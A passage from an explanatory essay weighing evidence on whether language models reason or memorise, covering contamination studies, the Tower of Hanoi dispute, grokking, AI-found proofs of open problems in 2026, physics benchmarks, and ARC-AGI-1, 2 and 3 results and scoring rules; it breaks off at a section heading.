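Patel had offered GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, as evidence of reasoning. Its questions had been on the internet since 2021, so models could have trained on them. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new questions of matching difficulty, written by people without help from AI. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, and several families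 of smaller models did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old questions word for word also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that training on those questions was part of the cause.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The strongest models' scores again fell only slightly.

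The Apple team then added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Scores fell by up to 65 per cent, and even o1-preview, an early version of o1, lost about 17 points. A solver that fills in a template by finding a use for every number would make this mistake, but so might a pupil who has learned that exam questions rarely contain irrelevant facts. The study did not compare the models with people.

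### The Tower of Hanoi

Apple's next study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), made puzzles longer instead of less familiar. It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

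The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The Apple team took these results as evidence that reasoning models have a basic limit and do not follow exact procedures consistently.

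Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as co-author, replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen argued that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits, and that models scored zero on some river-crossing puzzles because the puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under certain rules. When Lawsen asked models for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, instead of the moves themselves, they wrote it correctly.

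The objection about impossible puzzles is right, but output limits cannot explain all the failures. If a model uses about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, a Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes over 300,000 tokens, well above the Apple study's limit of 64,000. Ten discs take only about 10,000, yet models were already failing at that size. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) reran both puzzles. The models succeeded on solvable river crossings, even with more than 100 pairs of people. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages.

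Failure on a long puzzle does not by itself show that a model lacks the method. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will finish a ten-disc puzzle without a mistake about 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per move, it will almost never finish. People who know the method would probably slip too if they had to dictate a thousand moves with no discs in front of them. The program that Lawsen obtained is also ambiguous evidence, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models had surely seen such programs many times.

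### What a trained network stores

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of five million training documents had influenced the answers of two models. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical questions, they usually lacked the answer but tended to demonstrate the method, for instance as a formula or code, and the same documents influenced the answers to many questions that needed that method. This fits Chollet's account of stored programs better than the cruder account of stored answers, although five million documents are a small sample of the models' training data.

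A network's capacity also limits how much it can recite. For *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of different sizes and estimated that they store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 10 billion parameters could hold 4.5 gigabytes. If it trained on 10 trillion tokens of about four characters each, the training text would be roughly 40 terabytes, almost 9,000 times as much. Even if the text compressed very well, most of it could not fit. In the experiments, once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to memorise less about individual examples and generalise more. The limit applies to the training text as a whole, though, and a famous benchmark question that appears on hundreds of websites may well be stored word for word.

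Grokking, which Patel had raised with Chollet, gives the closest view of how a network can go from memorising answers to learning a rule. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny network to add on a clock face with 113 hours, showing it 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. The network first memorised these and eventually got nearly all the others right too.

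The researchers then worked out what the network was doing. It treats each number as an angle around a circle and combines two numbers, a and b, with the school formula

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where w sets how fast the angle turns. It then picks the answer c for which cos(w(a + b − c)) is largest, and that happens when c equals a + b on the clock. Several values of w together make the right answer stand out. Inside the network, this mechanism grew gradually while the test score was still poor, and the memorised sums faded only later. Training included a steady penalty on large parameters, and in these experiments the network did not grok without some such pressure.

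Chollet's phrase "memorization plus regularization" fairly describes that training process. But the finished network computes sums that were not in its training data, so the phrase does not show that the network only memorises. Nobody has analysed a large language model in the same detail, and results from one kind of sum are little evidence of how widely such a model's other methods generalise.

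### Proofs that were not in the training data

Contamination can explain a correct answer only if the answer was in the training data. In 2026, AI systems settled many mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found a better one using tools from algebraic number theory. These had been standard in that field for decades, but the mathematicians involved had considered them far-fetched for plane geometry, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Thomas Bloom, one of nine outside mathematicians who checked and commented on the proof, said a human discoverer would have had to bet against Erdős, spend serious time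 on a disproof and know this specialised theory well. He credited the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and wide technical knowledge.

Of the four ways to reach 5,050, this is the third, a combination of known methods, though it goes much further. The obvious combination also fails. Will Sawin of Princeton explained that using larger and larger pieces of a single richer number system only gives Erdős's old figure again. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer system at each step.

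OpenAI then published a selection of ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, followed by a much larger release on 6 October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families, reduced to 719 manuscripts after three were withdrawn. A single model produced them, mostly from one prompt, after trying about 4,000 problems. Most attempts therefore failed, but a system that could only repeat known solutions would not have solved any of the problems.

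The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is impractical to find even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. The proof is also evidence for the fourth way, devising a new method. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

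On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines long in Lean, a programming language in which a small program can check every step. A day later the non-profit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

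IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, had said in March that mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure that proving it needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. It is still unclear whether the proof contains either, because it is so long and rough that mathematicians are only beginning to extract its ideas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

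These results refute the claim that language models only recite, and count against the weaker claim that the models only fill in templates. In 2024 Chollet considered LLMs very poor at what he called synthesis, and a long proof of an open problem is synthesis even if every piece of it was familiar. The proofs are much weaker evidence about efficiency, which his definition of intelligence measures. The models were trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, and we cannot tell from a proof how much of it they needed.

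### Fifty calculations in physics

Open problems are famous and unusual, so it is also useful to test models on ordinary research tasks. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. With access to the web, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 each. Without the web, it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46.

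Many of the problems are variations on published work, so the test loosely resembles addition in base nine. For example, an earlier paper had analysed a type of black hole in five dimensions of space and time, and one problem requires the corresponding result in four. The solver has to adapt the equations and solve them numerically, taking care at the points where they break down. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which is the same kind of mistake as the pupil makes in writing 83. GPT-6 Astra adapted the formulas correctly.

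This success also depended on recall. Several problems require detailed formulas that no physicist is expected to know by heart, yet the leading models lost little accuracy when they could not look anything up. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

The physicists could not rule out that some solutions had leaked, because a few contributors had used AI tools while preparing their problems. But in several cases GPT-6 Astra's answer differed from the expert's, and on closer inspection the expert had made a subtle error. A model reciting leaked solutions would have repeated those errors.

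The problems call for skill and care but not great originality. Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. The one problem that no model solved worked in reverse, giving a curve and asking for an equation that would produce it. Its solution also depended on a loose reading of the question, so the failure is weak evidence of a general limit.

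### Easy questions, answered consistently

Models that can do all this still make mistakes that a child would not. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Like *GSM-Symbolic*, the test uses close variants. Its questions come in families of four, an original and three variations.

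The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The best of them reached 92.4 per cent. Faisal (2026) identifies this model as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The weakest of the 18 models fell by as much as 80 points between its best and its consistent results.

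Simple arithmetic explains most of this drop for the leading models. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ = 88.5 per cent of the time, which is close to the average of 85.8. The same five models also solved every family at least once in four tries, so their errors look more like occasional slips than missing abilities. GPT-4's failure in base nine was different, because it got most answers to an unfamiliar version wrong.

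The researchers also included an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once. The error rates therefore overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general. They still matter to anyone who wants to leave a model unattended, because even one error in thirty would mean that someone has to check its work.

Visual perception accounts for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helps much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also finds consistent weaknesses in current models. These weaknesses are a problem for the view that models have a single, general ability to reason, and equally for the view that they have only memorised, because pictures of mugs and signs are common in training data.

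### Keeping a skill and carrying it over

Unlike these tests, *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measures what a system learns from one task to the next, and it scores retention and transfer separately. Each system meets 200 puzzles based on 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1. Each rule reappears after a gap, always with a new grid. The system can ask for worked examples or submit guesses, but each example and each wrong guess uses one unit of a 16-unit budget, and a failure counts as using the full budget.

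Afterwards the researchers freeze the system and give it two tests. One has fresh puzzles built on the 25 familiar rules, and the other has 100 puzzles with rules it has never met. They compare its spending with that of the same system when its memory is wiped before every puzzle:

S = (spending without memory − spending with memory) / spending without memory

If a system uses 40 per cent of its budget without memory and 10 per cent with it, S is 0.75. A system that has stored one method per rule should do well only on the first test, while one that has become better at learning should do well on both.

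Systems that kept written notes behaved like the first kind. With expert instructions to write, check and store a program for each rule, the model GLM-5.3 Flash saved 74 per cent on familiar rules but only 7 per cent on new ones, which was not distinguishable from zero. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna showed the same pattern. Without such instructions, most systems stored so little useful information that they did not improve even on familiar rules.

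Changing a model's parameters had a different effect. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate how GLM solved the puzzles. After training, Qwen saved 57 per cent on familiar rules and 29 per cent on new ones. It solved about half of the new puzzles, compared with 13 to 26 out of 100 before. Some of the gain came from learning to use its software tools properly, but Lenton and colleagues show that this does not explain all of it.

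The result is relevant to Patel's suggestion that a developer might replace six months of learning on the job with a long enough set of notes. In this test, notes preserved particular skills but did not make the systems better learners. However, the evidence is early and comes mostly from small models on the easiest of the three ARC tests. The familiar and new puzzles also share many building blocks, and the successful learner needed a stronger model to teach it.

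### Skill where answers can be checked

The sceptics' best remaining argument is that the new skill may be limited to certain kinds of work. Training that rewards correct answers works best where a computer can check them. Lean can check any number of proofs, and a computer can test whether a program passes its tests. A model could become extraordinarily good at such work and remain mediocre elsewhere. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

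Evidence from physics gives some support for this. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the calculations, but AI agents had produced no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in a physicist's work. A physicist first has to choose a question worth asking, turn it into something calculable, and switch to a related question if it proves too hard. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching questions and tend to propose problems that dwell on details people find dull. The researchers admit that they cannot quantify these impressions.

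But training on checkable answers cannot be the whole explanation, because models still miscount the mugs without steam in a picture, and that count is as easy to check as a sum. The explanation also does not show that skill gained in mathematics does not carry over to other subjects. Models are hardest to measure on problems without a clear right answer, so part of their apparent weakness there may be due to a lack of good tests.

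## OpenAI's o3 and the second ARC test

ARC puzzles also have answers that a computer can check, and a model trained to reason was the first general language model to do well on them. OpenAI announced that model, o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize had tested a preview version on 100 hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet reported the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 scored 75.7 per cent and stayed within the $10,000 limit for the public leaderboard. With 1,024 attempts, which used about 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5 per cent. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model from the same year, had scored 5 per cent.

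*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers scaled up LLMs more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but greater size alone had not produced anything similar.

### Adapting during the test

Chollet attributed the jump to test-time adaptation, meaning any method that lets a system search, reason or update itself while working on a new task. Some of these methods, such as test-time training, change the model's parameters. In test-time training, a program makes altered copies of the three or so example pairs in a puzzle and trains the model briefly on them before it answers. Rotating and mirroring the grids turns three pairs into 24, and swapping colours makes thousands more. Chollet and colleagues first saw Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman use this approach in 2023. A year later the ARChitects, the team that won the ARC Prize contest, used it to score 53.5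 per cent.

The preview of o3 wrote out long chains of reasoning rather than changing its parameters. In these chains, a model can propose a rule, test it on the examples, and try another if it fails. ARC Prize's token counts work out to about 56,000 per attempt, roughly the length of a short novel, in both the cheap run and the expensive one. The extra computing power therefore went into more attempts rather than longer ones. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that, as she understood it, OpenAI then submitted the most common answer.

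OpenAI did not explain what o3 did during each attempt. Chollet guessed that it searched through many possible chains of thought, with a second model judging which were promising. Mitchell quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought o3 could be just a single language model writing text. Chollet had concluded from o3 that "architecture is everything". If Lambert was right, the architecture had hardly changed and the gain came from training, which is closer to what Patel's optimistic friends had predicted.

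On either account, o3 did what Chollet had said LLMs were very poor at. In his terms, GPT-4o fetched stored programs, while o3 recombined them into a new program for each puzzle. He called o3 "capable of adapting to tasks it has never encountered before" and told readers to revise their intuitions about AI. ARC Prize still attributes the improvement to this adaptation. According to its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the latest models without test-time adaptation were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

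Chollet nevertheless denied that o3 was an AGI. Even with the larger budget, it failed about 9 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles, including some that people find easy. He also believed that it depended on reasoning examples labelled by human experts, and that it could not run its plans as a computer program to see whether they worked. He expected it to score below 30 per cent on the next ARC test, where a smart person would score over 95 per cent. He wrote for ARC Prize that AGI would have arrived when people could no longer create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

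### Practice, price and search

OpenAI had trained the preview on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. Six months earlier Chollet had said that a score of 80 per cent would be impressive if the developers had not tried to anticipate the test, and the training arguably broke that condition. Mitchell had valued ARC because a solver was supposed to need hardly any practice with such puzzles. The counterargument is that the public puzzles exist to teach the format and the core knowledge, and that every hidden puzzle has a different rule.

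ARC Prize had not tested a version of the preview without this training. The nearest substitute is the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which was not directly trained on ARC, although its training data probably included some of the public puzzles from the web. It scored 41 per cent at its low reasoning setting and 53 per cent at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The drop from the preview's 75.7 per cent does not isolate the effect of training on ARC, because the released model also differed in other ways and had less computing power. But 53 per cent is ten times GPT-4o's score, and it is arguably better evidence of adaptation than the preview's 87.5 per cent.

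The cost of the preview's answers is uncertain because OpenAI never released that version, so ARC Prize estimates it from the prices of other models. Its current figures are $26 per puzzle for the cheaper run and $4,560 for the expensive one, while Chollet and colleagues give $200 and $20,000. People would do the same puzzles for about $5 each. The objection about cost was a good one in 2024, but it no longer holds. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at 17 cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

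Pfister and Jud argue in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that o3 succeeded through knowledge and the "massive trialling of possible solutions", not through intelligence. Mitchell had at first called o3's search brute force too, but withdrew the term in favour of "heuristic search", in which something learned guides the search towards promising options.

The numbers support her correction. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to colour a ten-by-ten grid with ten colours, so 1,024 blind guesses would almost certainly all be wrong, and o3 had already solved three-quarters of the puzzles with six attempts at each. If OpenAI did choose answers by vote, a single lucky success among a thousand failures would not have been chosen, because the model had to reach the right answer more often than almost any wrong one.

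Pfister and Jud are more convincing when they say that the method suits only some problems. An ARC puzzle comes with examples on which a solver can test a rule instantly and without risk, but a surgeon or a diplomat has no comparable way to test a decision. This limits how far the result extends beyond puzzles, but it does not show that the puzzle-solving was unintelligent, because people also try out rules in their heads and reject the ones that fail.

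Mitchell still doubted whether o3 had grasped the concepts in the puzzles. She recalled a neural network that had learned to play the video game Breakout very well, but whose performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. She wanted o3 tested on variations of each puzzle and on the same concepts in other settings. She also thought 100 puzzles were too few for strong conclusions. With that many, chance alone could move a score of 75.7 per cent by about eight points either way.

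### Harder puzzles

Chollet and colleagues started work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021 and released it in March 2025. Like the first test, it uses coloured grids and permits two answers. The designers tried to leave out puzzles that brute-force search could solve. The new grids tend to be larger and contain more objects, and the puzzles' rules interact.

In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes, and fit each shape into the hole that matches it. In another, the solver has to place objects one after another, with each position depending on the one before. Some puzzles define their own symbols. In one of these, a small key shows coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes, and the solver has to paint each shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. No single stored operation solves such a puzzle, so the solver has to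 combine several.

The changes were effective against brute-force search. Icecuber's program, which won in 2020, solved 17 per cent of the semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. The changes were equally effective against newer methods, with the ARChitects' program falling from 56 per cent to 2.5 and the released o3 from 53 per cent to 3.0. Chollet and colleagues regard any score under 5 per cent as noise, so no system had a meaningful score in May 2025.

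Although the test was designed to remain difficult after o3, scores rose from noise level to nearly perfect in 18 months. In August 2025 GPT-5 reached 9.9 per cent and xAI's Grok 4 about 16, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. By December Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2025). The company Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31 to 54 per cent with a harness that made the model check and revise its answers repeatedly, though this increased the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to about $30. Google's Gemini Deep Think later reached 85 per cent, and in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent at 50 cents a puzzle.

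### What people scored

ARC Prize lists the human score on ARC-AGI-2 as 100 per cent because each puzzle was solved by at least two people. No individual is known to have solved them all. Chollet and colleagues paid 407 members of the public $115 to $150, plus $5 for each correct solution, to work on candidate puzzles in a conference room. The participants solved 62 per cent of the grids they attempted, typically in a little over two minutes. The researchers dropped any puzzle that fewer than two people could solve.

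Estimates of the average person's score depend on which puzzles one counts. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 60 per cent. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts only the puzzles used to rank commercial models. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each of these puzzles solved it, a success rate of at most 53 per cent. By that measure, AI had matched the average participant by the end of 2025. The participants may have been able to do better, since the payment scheme rewarded them for leaving hard puzzles for easier ones.

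These figures weaken the claim that the puzzles are easy for people and hard for AI. In May 2025 the gap was between 3 per cent for AI and roughly 55 for people, not 100. That is still very large, but a puzzle that nearly half of a group of paid adults fail is not obviously easy, and Chollet's test for AGI depends on tasks being easy for people.

The LessWrong post also predicted that no system would ever score above 95 per cent, partly because some puzzles might have more than one defensible answer. GPT-6.2 Astra has since done so. Perhaps few of the puzzles were ambiguous. Or a model that has seen many ARC puzzles may have learned which kinds of rule their designers prefer, which would help it choose between equally logical answers.

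### Specialists and very small networks

Some systems have done well on the puzzles without being good at much else. NVARC, a team from the chip company Nvidia, won the 2025 contest with 24 per cent on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The team trained a small language model, with 4 billion parameters, on many synthetic puzzles, then used test-time training on each hidden one. The contest rules allowed 12 hours for 240 puzzles, or three minutes each, and NVARC's answers cost about 20 cents each. A few months earlier GPT-5, which could write software and draft legal documents, had scored less than half NVARC's percentage on a separate set of puzzles that people find equally hard.

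*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that even smaller networks scored respectably. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters and no pretraining on text. It starts with a rough answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes, then alternates between updating the notes and improving the answer, up to 16 times. It scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, slightly above the released o3 at its low setting, and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

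CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and is not trained before the test. For each puzzle it starts with random parameters and spends about 20 minutes on a single gaming graphics card searching for the shortest description of that puzzle's grids, including the missing one. The idea is that a short description has to capture the puzzle's rule. It solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 4 per cent in ARC-AGI-2.

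NVARC and CompressARC pose opposite problems for the test. NVARC's score shows that developers can raise a system's skill at ARC by training it on practice puzzles, just as Chollet said in 2019 that they could with chess. CompressARC cannot have memorised any puzzles, and it learns from about three examples, which is close to the minimum possible experience. Apart from what its designers built into the network, it is the kind of learner that Chollet's formula rewards. Yet it can only solve coloured-grid puzzles, so a system can evidently learn efficiently within one format without having any breadth.

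None of these systems came near 95 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, so their results show only that a moderate score there does not require general ability. On ARC-AGI-1, the evidence suggests that even a high score does not require it. According to ARC Prize, a large collection of cheap contest programs could together solve 81 per cent of that test's private puzzles by the end of 2024.

### Signs of practice in the leading models

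ARC Prize suspects that the leading commercial models have had a lot of practice too. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it supplied the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC data must be well represented in the model.

The colour code is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, but weak evidence that training on them explains its score. The public puzzles and programs for displaying them have been online since 2019, so any model trained on web pages could have picked up the code. Knowing that 3 means green also does not help to find a puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell how much this familiarity helped, or whether developers intended it.

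*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could deliberately train a model for ARC tests. The developer asks the model to invent puzzles in the ARC style, has it solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains it on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. Eventually the practice puzzles cover the range of possible rules so densely that any hidden puzzle resembles several of them, and the model needs little or no adaptation during the test. Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent this, because the method works without access to them as long as they are similar in design to the public ones.

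Chollet had called a smaller-scale version of this manoeuvre cheating in June 2024. ARC Prize now describes it as a new kind of overfitting, and advises benchmark designers to make their hidden tests differ in kind from anything they publish. It also concludes that current models can reason only where they have enough knowledge of a field and where something can check their answers. The mathematical proofs of 2026 meet both conditions. ARC Prize adds that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. That seems overstated, since a physicist reasons far better about black holes than about contract law. People may instead differ from models in how much knowledge they need before they can begin to reason.

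### What a high score supports

Measuring intelligence under the skill-acquisition definition requires knowing the priors and experience behind an ARC-AGI-2 score as well as the score itself. OpenAI has not disclosed those priors and experience.

The score shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can infer unstated rules from a few examples and combine several of them. It is much weaker evidence that the model would learn an unfamiliar kind of task as quickly as a person. A low score can be more informative. The drop in o3's score from 53 per cent to 3 per cent on puzzles in the same format showed that the model's ability was narrow, however it had acquired it.

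Under the economic definition, solving the puzzles has no value in itself, so a score matters only if it predicts performance at work. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that it does. It says the first two tests signalled the arrival of reasoning models, which then made AI coding tools a commercial success, and it calls ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint this change. But on the day OpenAI announced o3's ARC-AGI-1 result, it also announced the model's large jump on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems.

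An individual system's score on the puzzles is also only loosely related to its usefulness in other work. NVARC beat GPT-5 on the puzzles but could not have replaced it in an office. GPT-6.2 Astra solves almost all of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but Every, a company that tries out new models on its own writing, coding and design, reported that nobody on its team of 30 loved it. Every also found that the model stopped too early when asked to build complete programs. People working on hard mathematics were more enthusiastic.

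AA-AnalystAgent tests models on real spreadsheets and reports rather than puzzles. One task is to work out what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If its errors were independent across attempts, it would be right about 91 per cent of the time on a single attempt.

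## ARC-AGI-3 and the scores of GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's third test, was released in March 2026. It is meant to measure how well a player finds out what matters by trying things, as people often have to when they start a new job. Earlier ARC puzzles came with worked examples, but ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the coloured shapes are and what counts as winning.

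In one of the games, cd82, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner of the screen. Nobody tells the player that the shape is a bucket or that the pattern is the target. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities the games are meant to test, all of which cd82 requires. Exploration means pressing keys to see what they do. Modelling means turning those observations into rules that predict what will happen next. Goal-setting means guessing that the pattern is the target. Planning and execution means working out a series of turns and dips, and changing it when something unexpected happens.

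The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Players can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until they act, so fast reflexes are no help. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. The designers assumed only core knowledge, as in the first two tests, and left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked whether one program that played two of the games could be at most half the combined length of two separate programs, since that would mean the games were probably too similar.

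ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It uses 55 hidden ones, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps another 55 for its contest. It designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones because it suspected that models had practised on imitations of the earlier puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

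### Counting moves

The score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize counts only a person's first run at a game, so that it measures learning and not memory. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the AI completes it in a moves, then

level score = (h / a)²

If a person needs 10 moves to finish a level and the AI needs 100, the AI scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1 per cent. Taking twice as many moves as a person earns 25 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero, and a very quick finish can earn at most 115 per cent. In official tests, ARC Prize saves money by stopping the AI at five times the human number of moves, so it would stop the AI in this example after 50. Any level completed within that limit scores at least 4 per cent.

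Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose a game has six levels, each with a baseline of 10 moves. An AI takes 10 moves on each of the first two levels and 20 on each of the next three, and never finishes the sixth. It earns 1 + 2 + (3 + 4 + 5) × 0.25 = 6 points out of 21, or about 29 per cent. The final score is the average over all the games.

At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, The Decoder reported in March. In April ARC Prize replaced this with the median player on each level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a single lucky early choice could otherwise set the standard. ARC Prize also raised the cap on a level's score from 100 to 115 per cent. Together the changes added about half a percentage point to scores. The median applies to every later result, including all of Astra's.

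This median covers only people who completed the level. If an even number did, the baseline is the slower of the two middle results, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. So if only two people completed a level, the AI has to match the slower one.

ARC Prize says people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game finished it. In its records for the public games, players finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent.

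The forum user momom2 described the contrast between 100 per cent for people and under 1 per cent for AI as "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measure to get the result it wanted. The contrast was certainly exaggerated, but squaring the ratio does not explain why AI scored so low. A model that completed only the first of six levels in every game, as quickly as people did, would have scored 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, and no leading model was doing that well in March.

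### From 0.5 per cent to 7.8

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of those two newer models, which did no better. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one key turned the bucket and another dipped or poured paint, but it never combined the two facts. The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that did not apply. In Chollet's terms, they were retrieving stored programs when they needed to write new ones.

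Completing a level could also mislead the models. In another game, Opus completed the first level with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, kept to that idea on the second level and got stuck.

In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games. OpenAI found even this puzzlingly low for a model that had solved an old maths problem and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Bigio and Sanders concluded from its attempts that much of the confusion came from the harness.

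### What the model can remember

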